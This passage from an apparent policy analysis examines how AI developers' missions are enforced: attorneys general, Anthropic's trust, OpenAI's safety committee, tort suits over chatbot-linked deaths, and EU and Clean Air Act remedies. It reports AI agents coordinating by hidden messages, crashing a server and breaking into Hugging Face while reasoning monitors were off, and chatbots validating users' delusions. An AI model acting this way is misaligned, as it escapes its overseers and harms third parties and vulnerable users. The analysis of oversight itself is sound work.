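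Bonta filed the case in the San Francisco Superior Court, the court named in the memorandum. But neither claim Boone describes depends on the memorandum or on charity law, and Bonta could bring similar claims against a developer that had never been a charity. He may have had good tactical reasons for not relying on charity law. A nuisance claim is about the danger the company created, whereas to win under charity law he would probably have to show that the nonprofit's part-time directors had failed in their duties, and they might answer that nobody had told them about the problem.

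Other states have also used general laws, which require no special power over OpenAI's mission. Boone counts at least eight that were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. In August, fifteen states demanded an explanation of the hack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

There is less evidence that either attorney general has enforced the 2025 commitments themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed all twenty in September and found that OpenAI had not yet published its first annual mission report. OpenAI had also promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not named one. Both were due around the end of October, so neither was late.

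The group could confirm that OpenAI was complying with only five of the twenty commitments. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. One of the eight was the promise to meet the attorneys general regularly, but there is no public information about how often they meet or what they discuss. The group thought OpenAI might be breaking three others, including its promise to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources. The group opposed the restructuring and may be a harsh judge, but it gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on many points that outsiders couldn't check.

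### Money, elections and information

California's attorney general also supervises the state's other charities and enforces its consumer, environmental and criminal laws. Jennings's review of a single restructuring took more than a year. OpenAI can afford a large legal team, and an office that has to choose its cases may reasonably decide not to bring one over a late report.

Both attorneys general also have to win elections. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reported that a new political entity linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of advertising in Delaware's 2026 Democratic primary for attorney general. The voters are a tiny part of the humanity that the nonprofit is supposed to benefit. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble discusses jobs and tax revenue at length. Bonta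 listed the promise to stay among his achievements in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025). A translator in Nairobi gains nothing from that promise. A company that can threaten to leave also has some leverage over an official whose voters want it to stay.

Elections can also encourage enforcement. An attorney general who sues over the Hugging Face hack, which made headlines, looks tough to voters. But few voters will hear whether the nonprofit has appointed a second independent director, although that might do more to prevent the next incident.

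An attorney general's decision not to act is hard to challenge. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has written to Bonta repeatedly since the restructuring. In a statement published by the Economic Security Project, it complained that his deal had failed to protect the nonprofit's mission or its money. It also sent him a letter, reported by ArcaMax, saying that Altman and three other current or former OpenAI insiders had owned shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI. The coalition called this evidence of self-dealing and cited the California law on such transactions. Bonta can investigate the allegation or ignore it, and the coalition has no right to a decision.

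The coalition learned of those shareholdings from Cerebras's filing to go public. This is a problem for the memorandum, because the attorney general states in it that he is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told him. His promise not to object to the restructuring depends on OpenAI having left out nothing important. If it did leave something out, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him, but only once he had discovered the omission. Sometimes OpenAI itself doesn't know what has happened. According to Not For Private Gain, it took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the hack.

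Bonta and Jennings could reduce some of these problems without new laws. They could publish the dates and agendas of their meetings with OpenAI and say in advance what they will do if a mission report is late or empty. Bonta could also authorise a well-funded watchdog to sue as a relator over promises that are easy to check, such as the report and the second director. The watchdog would pay for the case, and Bonta could stop it if it became a nuisance.

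## Can a trust or committee inside the company's structure enforce its mission?

State attorneys general supervise OpenAI from outside and depend heavily on what the company tells them. Some companies also have a mission guardian, which is a trust, committee or board that has power over the company and is responsible for protecting its stated purpose. Its members usually have no financial stake in the company, but they hold votes, vetoes or contract rights that ordinary shareholders lack. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent with a safety committee. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had an independent board since the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000.

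According to Anthropic's web page *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. A guardian that elects directors can replace them simply because it thinks they are treating people badly, whereas a shareholder who sues them must overcome Delaware's safe harbour.

Whether a trust or committee would enforce the company's mission depends on who appoints its members, who can remove them and how much they know. It also depends on whether anyone can sue them for neglecting the people they are supposed to protect.

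### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has five classes of shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), and only two of them carry a claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, adding up to 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
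| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains, based on the final prospectus, that shareholders elect the other three directors in the general vote. The founders' single share has more votes than all the Class A shares combined, so the founders choose those three. If no majority of the seven founders agrees, their share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but this won't reduce their voting power. The founders' share lapses once their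 holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

The trust can fill only three of its four board seats without anyone else's consent. It nominates the fourth person, the board's seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them, and Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the committee. If the committee refuses, the employees vote on the decision, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The same applies if the trust wants to remove the seventh director without alleging misconduct.

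The trust's own power helped to put a founder on that committee. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors to handle nominations, but a "controlled company" is exempt, and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee, as the Reuters journalists Dastin and Kerber report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

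Suppose the trustees think Anthropic is releasing models recklessly. They can replace three directors with more cautious people on their own authority. If the founders' three directors disagree with the new directors, the seventh director has the deciding vote. The trustees can't replace her if both the committee and the employees refuse, and the founders can't install their own candidate because the trust nominates the director. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together.

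The employees might well side with the founders. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. According to *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that the turmoil put at risk.

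Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and they would be voting on one director, not on their chief executive's job. But many own stock, so a long delay to a profitable model would cost them money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who leaves for a rival also loses her Class E stock. So the people who object most strongly to how Anthropic is run may be among the first to lose their vote.

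The trust has also been slow to fill its board seats. Its appointees first made up a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. If the same rule applies now, the trust gives the chief executive the deciding vote by leaving one of its seats empty.

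### The trustees and their powers

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which makes them more independent than its employees or founders, but at least two of them also run other organisations.

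Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. The company chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. A translator who has lost her clients to Claude has no say in these choices.

The trustees also can't give Anthropic orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If all the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the board against releasing it and then start replacing directors, but the model might already be in use by the time the new directors met. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees might not be able to remove a majority of the board.

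The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have better access to information than most outsiders. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's original terms as Anthropic's lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Those terms let the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees' right to make these requests comes from an agreement with the company, so they could presumably sue if the company broke it.

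A right to request information is most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. Anthropic's charter partly deals with this by requiring advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can then try to stop the transfer through the directors they elected.

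### A trust without beneficiaries

An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can enforce it. If a father leaves money in trust for his daughter and the trustee spends it on himself, the daughter can sue. Courts traditionally refused to recognise most trusts that had a purpose but no beneficiaries, because nobody could enforce them. Charitable trusts were the main exception, since the attorney general could enforce them. Delaware now also allows purpose trusts that aren't charities.

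Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines profit with its mission and a commitment to the people it affects. The translator is one of those people, but she isn't a beneficiary and can't sue the trustees for ignoring her.

The original trust agreement allowed only Anthropic, or a group of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, to enforce the trust. So if the trustees stopped paying attention to safety, only the company they were supposed to watch and its larger investors could sue them. Both would have more reason to sue trustees for being too strict than for neglecting safety.

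Such a suit would also be hard to win. The trustees have to weigh profit, the mission and the interests of affected people, so they, much like directors, can defend nearly any decision as a reasonable balance. A plaintiff would have a better chance if the trustees had broken a specific rule, for example by taking money from a competitor.

Until recently, outsiders couldn't check most of this. In October 2026, three years after Anthropic set up the trust, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. According to Rijo, Anthropic published the trust agreement a few days later as an exhibit to its filing.

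### The investors' way out

Anthropic set up the trust so that a supermajority of stockholders could get rid of it by changing its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions, and wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a blog post written before the listing, cited the same provision as a reason to doubt that the trust had much power.

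It isn't clear that other shareholders kept the ability to override Anthropic's trust when the company went public. The charter in force shortly before the listing had no mechanism for this, so loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

Even if the agreement still lets a supermajority end the trust, outside investors may no longer be able to use that power by themselves. The founders now hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so if the supermajority is a share of that vote, nobody can reach it without them. Amazon and Google, which each own more than 13 percent of the company, have no general vote. The founders would then have taken over most of the investors' power to end the trust. This would protect the trustees from shareholders who wanted faster profits, but not from the people who run the company.

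The trust's share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust loses it. Reuters reports that directors would then still have to follow the public benefit provisions, including the balancing duty, which has so far been very hard to enforce.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger formal powers, which the attorneys general secured in 2025. It can remove the company's directors as well as appoint them, and the directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release or require the company to reduce a risk first.

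OpenAI's committee has used its power over releases, and Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models in many other cases by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony in its September 2026 review and adds that Kolter reported no pushback.

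This is the best evidence so far that a guardian has changed what an AI developer does. But OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for anything very expensive.

The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear. The company gave it a right to approve actions relating to safety and security, but hasn't published the contract or explained which decisions that right covers. If a test crashes a server, for example, engineers may regard repairing the server and carrying on as routine maintenance, while a safety committee might want to know why the test caused the crash.

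Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who doesn't also sit on the company's board, though he can attend that board's meetings as an observer. If the company's directors released a dangerous model to beat a competitor, the nonprofit's remedy would be to remove them, so nearly all its directors would be voting on their own jobs. The two directors who joined in July 2026 serve on both boards, and each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to name on its website.

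The committee also has no known staff of its own, and its members are part-time. The nonprofit has plenty of money, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion and it plans to give away at least $1 billion in a year. It has hired people to run its grants, but by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's committee is supposed to check whether the company is safe.

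### The committee and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 700 of the AI agents OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and copied some of its private code. OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop them, according to Not For Private Gain.

In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were sending each other messages, but didn't understand the significance of this. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI resumed testing three days later. The company's system for monitoring what models are thinking wasn't running on these tests.

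Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation. If the committee knew in June and agreed that testing should continue, it made a serious mistake, and if it didn't know, it had no chance to use its power to intervene.

The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, wouldn't have helped, because these models did their damage before release. Its job also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably have demanded a safer test. To do that in time, it would have needed to hear about the agents' messages in May or the suspicious activity in June. A small staff with direct access to incident reports could have alerted the committee. Part-time directors who rely on management's briefings will usually hear about a problem only after management has decided it is serious.

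### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the merger contract made an independent board responsible for the company's social mission and left its finances and operations to Unilever. The board could go to court to protect that mission. Its independent directors chose their own successors, so Unilever couldn't easily replace them.

For two decades the Ben & Jerry's board kept its disagreements with Unilever mostly private. In 2021 it announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board objected to sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever opposed the decision. Boycotts followed, and several American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion, as Gioino reports. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. The boycotts probably don't explain the whole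 fall, because Unilever also made an unpopular bid for the drug company GSK's consumer health business in that period.

In 2022 Unilever sold the licensee permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories. The independent board sued in federal court in New York, arguing that the contract gave it the final say. The judge refused to block the sale while the case went on because he found the harm the board feared, such as customer confusion about the company's values, too speculative. The two sides settled that December, and the sale stood. According to the board's later court filings, Unilever promised in the settlement to respect the board's role and to provide $5 million for human rights groups.

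The board got some money for its causes and a new promise, but did not overturn the decision it had sued over. It sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping Ben & Jerry's from speaking out about Gaza. It later accused Unilever of removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025. Unilever then spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, which introduced term limits that forced out the independent board's chair.

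A contract let the board bring a case that neither the brand's customers nor people in the territories could have brought. But the contract couldn't make a court act quickly, or make an owner cooperate with a board the owner wanted to get rid of. An AI developer's guardian would also have trouble getting a judge to act quickly if it sued to stop a release, since the harm would also lie in the future and might look speculative.

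### Do guardians defeat their own missions?

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his doctoral student Idan Reiter argue in a 2026 paper that guardians can fail both investors and the mission, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". Ben & Jerry's independent board cost Unilever's shareholders a lot of money, and the licensee gained permanent rights to sell the ice cream where the board least wanted it sold. OpenAI's directors removed Altman in 2023 because they didn't trust him, but he returned with a friendlier board. Several leading safety researchers later left. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it.

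Fried doesn't think OpenAI's restructuring solved the problem. He thinks the nonprofit's current directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023, although he expects them to be cautious. He prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, as he described it before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. He argues that this "kill switch" would make the trustees back off before they did anything investors really hated. If the founders now control the switch, his argument needs revising, because it relied on investors to keep the trustees in check.

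Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians could override investors, which is very little evidence. The two failures became famous because they were dramatic, and a guardian that quietly gets a model delayed by a month doesn't attract the same attention. OpenAI's committee seems to have done this at least twice, and Ben & Jerry's board had twenty years of influence before the fight that ruined its relationship with Unilever.

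Their category is also narrow. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three quarters of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk with little more than a quarter of its shares, and ordinary investors have bought the rest for decades. Part of the foundation's purpose is to support science and humanitarian work. Because the foundation owns so much stock, it also loses money when the company does, which probably makes it more careful than Ben & Jerry's directors were. OpenAI's nonprofit is similar in having a large stake, but that stake also gives it a reason to allow the release of a profitable model.

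The guardians may not have left their missions worse off than having no guardian would have. Unilever would presumably have kept selling ice cream in the territories even without an independent board. The case against OpenAI's old board is stronger, because the directors lost their seats and any influence over safety, but nobody knows what Altman would have done under a board that never challenged him.

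Costing investors money doesn't in itself mean a guardian has failed either, because a guardian that never did so would be useless to everyone else. Suppose delaying a model by six months would cost Anthropic's investors $50 billion and spare the public a serious cyberattack. The public would most need the trustees to insist on the delay in such a case, which is also when investors with a kill switch would be most likely to use it. Fried could fairly reply that investors and staff will find a way to overthrow a guardian that costs them this much, as they did at OpenAI without any kill switch.

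Fried's evidence seems to apply more to guardians that make one enormous demand than to those that make many modest ones. Managers can accept a month's delay more easily than the loss of their chief executive. OpenAI's committee may therefore do more good by asking for safer tests every few weeks than the old board did by firing Altman.

Guardians could probably ask for more if they explained their decisions better. When OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, they gave staff little reason to take their side beyond one vague phrase about candour. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its safety committee has delayed models. If the committee routinely published its reasons, employees and attorneys general could judge whether it was right, and managers would find it harder to overrule the committee quietly.

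## Can people harmed by AI sue the developer themselves?

A person injured by an AI system can sue its developer without owning shares in the company. Tort law, which covers wrongs other than breach of contract, gives the right to sue to whoever suffered the injury. If that person has died, their estate or close relatives can sue instead.

Someone harmed by AI can also ask for damages, so lawyers will often take the case for a share of the money. Damages are rarely available in suits over the balancing duty, and almost nobody brings those suits. By December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 suits alleging that ChatGPT had harmed users or people around them, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

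### What a plaintiff must prove

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of damage.

American judges often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge's owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) times the loss it would cause (L). Suppose a chatbot developer could spend $5 million a year on staff to review accounts that its software flags for violent threats. Without those staff, it expects a 40 percent chance each year of an attack that does $20 million of harm. The expected loss is $8 million a year, which is more than the staff would cost, so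 by Hand's formula the developer is careless if it doesn't hire them.

This is a much stricter kind of balancing than the directors' version. A dollar of the victim's loss counts as much as a dollar of the company's costs, and a jury decides whether the company weighed them correctly. Under Delaware's safe harbour, a judge asks little more than whether the directors were informed and disinterested. Juries rarely have numbers as neat as these, and judges usually just tell jurors to ask what a reasonable company would have done.

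The plaintiff in a product liability claim must show that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning, and that the defect hurt her. She generally doesn't have to prove carelessness. In California, one of the two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury. Shareholders can't require a benefit corporation's directors to justify their balancing of interests in this way.

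The families suing OpenAI make both kinds of claim. Court papers filed in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) list alleged design defects, including ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree with users. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, also claim negligence. They say OpenAI's system had stored extensive information about his suicidal thoughts but kept validating them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

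OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is a service, so the strict rules for products don't apply. Even if it wins that argument, it could still face trials. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge decided that social media platforms weren't products but let young users' negligence claims against them go ahead. In those trials, the families suing OpenAI would have to prove that it was careless, and OpenAI would no longer have to justify its design.

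### Garcia and Raine

The first prominent lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot ended in a settlement. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. According to slides from George Mason University (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, that product liability law doesn't cover a service or "intangible content and ideas", and that it owed no legal duty.

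In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also accepted that the app could be a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026. No appeal court reviewed her ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

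Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI mainly disputed causation, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both could be true without defeating the claim, since California law requires the defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one.

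In February 2026, a judge coordinated the Raines' case with eleven others and halted all of them until a single trial judge took over. The Raines, who had sued before most of the other plaintiffs, opposed the coordination. It saves the parties from arguing the same points in twelve separate cases, but it delays the families whose cases are furthest ahead. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and the parties are still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product.

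New plaintiffs continue to sue AI developers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five private complaints in two days in October. One came from Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April. Habib can't vote in California and owns no shares in OpenAI, but he can sue the company in its home court.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

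Stein-Erik Soelberg talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours before he killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut in 2025. Her executor, First County Bank, sued OpenAI that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted his delusions and built on them until he saw his mother as an enemy. It is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft, which it accuses of approving the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT despite knowing that safety testing had been cut short (Fortune, 2025). This case is also in the San Francisco group, although the bank, like the Raines, opposed coordination.

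Soelberg's estate brought its own suit in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, and he refused in April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against others is a separate question from whether it encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI may have known about one risk and not the other. This distinction matters for anyone hurt by someone else's use of a chatbot, because it means the bank can't simply reuse the evidence from the suicide cases. The ruling lets both suits continue but doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable in either.

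When an AI harms someone who wasn't using it, the hardest thing for that person to prove is often that the developer owed them a duty of care. American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable victim must take reasonable care to protect that victim.

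OpenAI says it has no such duty. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June for describing gun violence. Its staff debated telling the police but decided against it. She later opened a second account. Victims, families and the province sued. On December 7, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it isn't in a psychotherapist's position, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

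This is a reasonable argument against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. It is much weaker against a claim that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, because a company doesn't need a special relationship with people to owe them care over dangers it creates. California has also let bystanders sue over defective products since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a car with an allegedly faulty drive shaft swerved into another vehicle. If ChatGPT is a product, a bystander has much the same claim as a user, so whether it counts as one may matter even more to Adams's estate than to the Raines.

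Non-users also face the problem that the killer's own choice can break the chain of causation, unless the developer could have foreseen something like it. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Van Rootselaar, whose account OpenAI's own staff had discussed. OpenAI points out, according to Bot Mutiny, that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her to see a professional more than 500 times. A jury might take those refusals as evidence of good safeguards, or it might wonder why nobody looked harder at someone who had been refused so often.

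People harmed by AI may also have trouble getting evidence. A dead user's parents may find the chats on his phone, but a stranger he attacked has no access to them. Fortune reported that OpenAI had declined to give Adams's estate the full history of her son's conversations. Courts can correct this once a case is under way. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 to keep all discussion of the shooter's chats under seal. She allowed only narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons, and postponed a decision on the complete logs.

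One woman got a court order against OpenAI before she suffered worse harm. She sued anonymously in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She also alleged that OpenAI's software had deactivated his account in August 2025, that a human reviewer had restored it the next day, and that the company had later failed to act when she reported the abuse. OpenAI suspended the account again the day before she sued. At an emergency hearing four days after she filed, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing on May 6 and to give her lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

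Her case was unusually suited to quick action because she could name the man, the account and the danger. A judge could do less for someone who feared that an unknown user might one day attack her. Still, although she owned no shares, she got a court to act faster than most shareholders ever have.

### Europe's rules on defective software

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. That settles, for the EU, the question OpenAI and the families are disputing. Member states must write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software.

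Any individual can claim, whether or not she bought or used the product, and her heirs can claim if she has died. She doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not if the property or data was used only for professional purposes. A developer can't avoid liability through its terms of use. It also can't reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the harm, and this rule would help a family in the position of Adams's.

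The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

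People harmed by a chatbot's advice may still have trouble claiming, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper wasn't defective merely because its health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice should be treated the same way. The better view is probably that a program that generates harmful advice is defectively designed, unlike a printed column, which is only text, but courts will have to decide.

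The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, or discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, including some claims for these harms. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in certain cases, that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant rejected by a hiring model because of her sex must therefore rely mostly on national law and existing discrimination rules.

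### Neighbours of a data centre

Legislatures can also give standing to people who would struggle to prove a tort. A family living near a gas turbine will have great difficulty proving that its nitrogen oxides, and not pollution from traffic or an oil refinery, caused their daughter's asthma. Section 304 of America's Clean Air Act lets any person sue a polluter who repeatedly breaks an emission limit or runs a major source of pollution without the required permit, so the family could sue over such a violation without proving what caused the asthma.

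The plaintiff must first give 60 days' notice, so that regulators and the company can act, and she can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court. If she wins, the judge can order the company to comply and impose penalties of more than $120,000 per day of violation. The penalties go mostly to the US Treasury, but she gets cleaner air. She also often recovers her lawyers' fees, which removes one of the main obstacles to suits over the balancing duty.

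Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave neighbours a reason to use this law. In 2024 it opened a data centre in south Memphis, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, and brought in dozens of gas turbines to power it without first getting air permits. In county officials' view, temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. About two weeks later the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, with pollution limits. xAI had applied for that permit in January, so the threat may have sped up the decision without causing it.

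The dispute then moved a few miles south to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI used more unpermitted turbines for a second data centre. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 that it intended to sue. State regulators approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March, and in April the NAACP sued in federal court over the turbines that xAI had been running without a permit. If violations were repeated, a new permit doesn't automatically cancel the penalties for earlier days.

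xAI had itself been a benefit corporation under Nevada law until May 2024, shortly before the turbines arrived. Keeping that status would have done very little for Boxtown, whose residents could not have enforced it. The Clean Air Act is more useful to them because it sets a definite rule, and a judge can check whether a turbine has a permit without deciding how much a neighbour's lungs are worth. But once xAI has a valid permit and obeys it, the neighbours can't use section 304 to argue that the company should have built somewhere else.

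### What Congress can't grant

Congress could copy the Clean Air Act and let anyone affected by an AI developer's decisions sue over them, but federal courts would dismiss many of those suits. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, and the Supreme Court takes this to mean that a plaintiff must have a concrete injury, even if a statute authorizes the suit.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A class of 8,185 people sued under a statute that let consumers recover damages. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that these people could claim damages because the harm resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but they had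 not shown that TransUnion sent it to anyone. In an opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, the Court ruled by five votes to four that they had no standing because they had not shown concrete harm.

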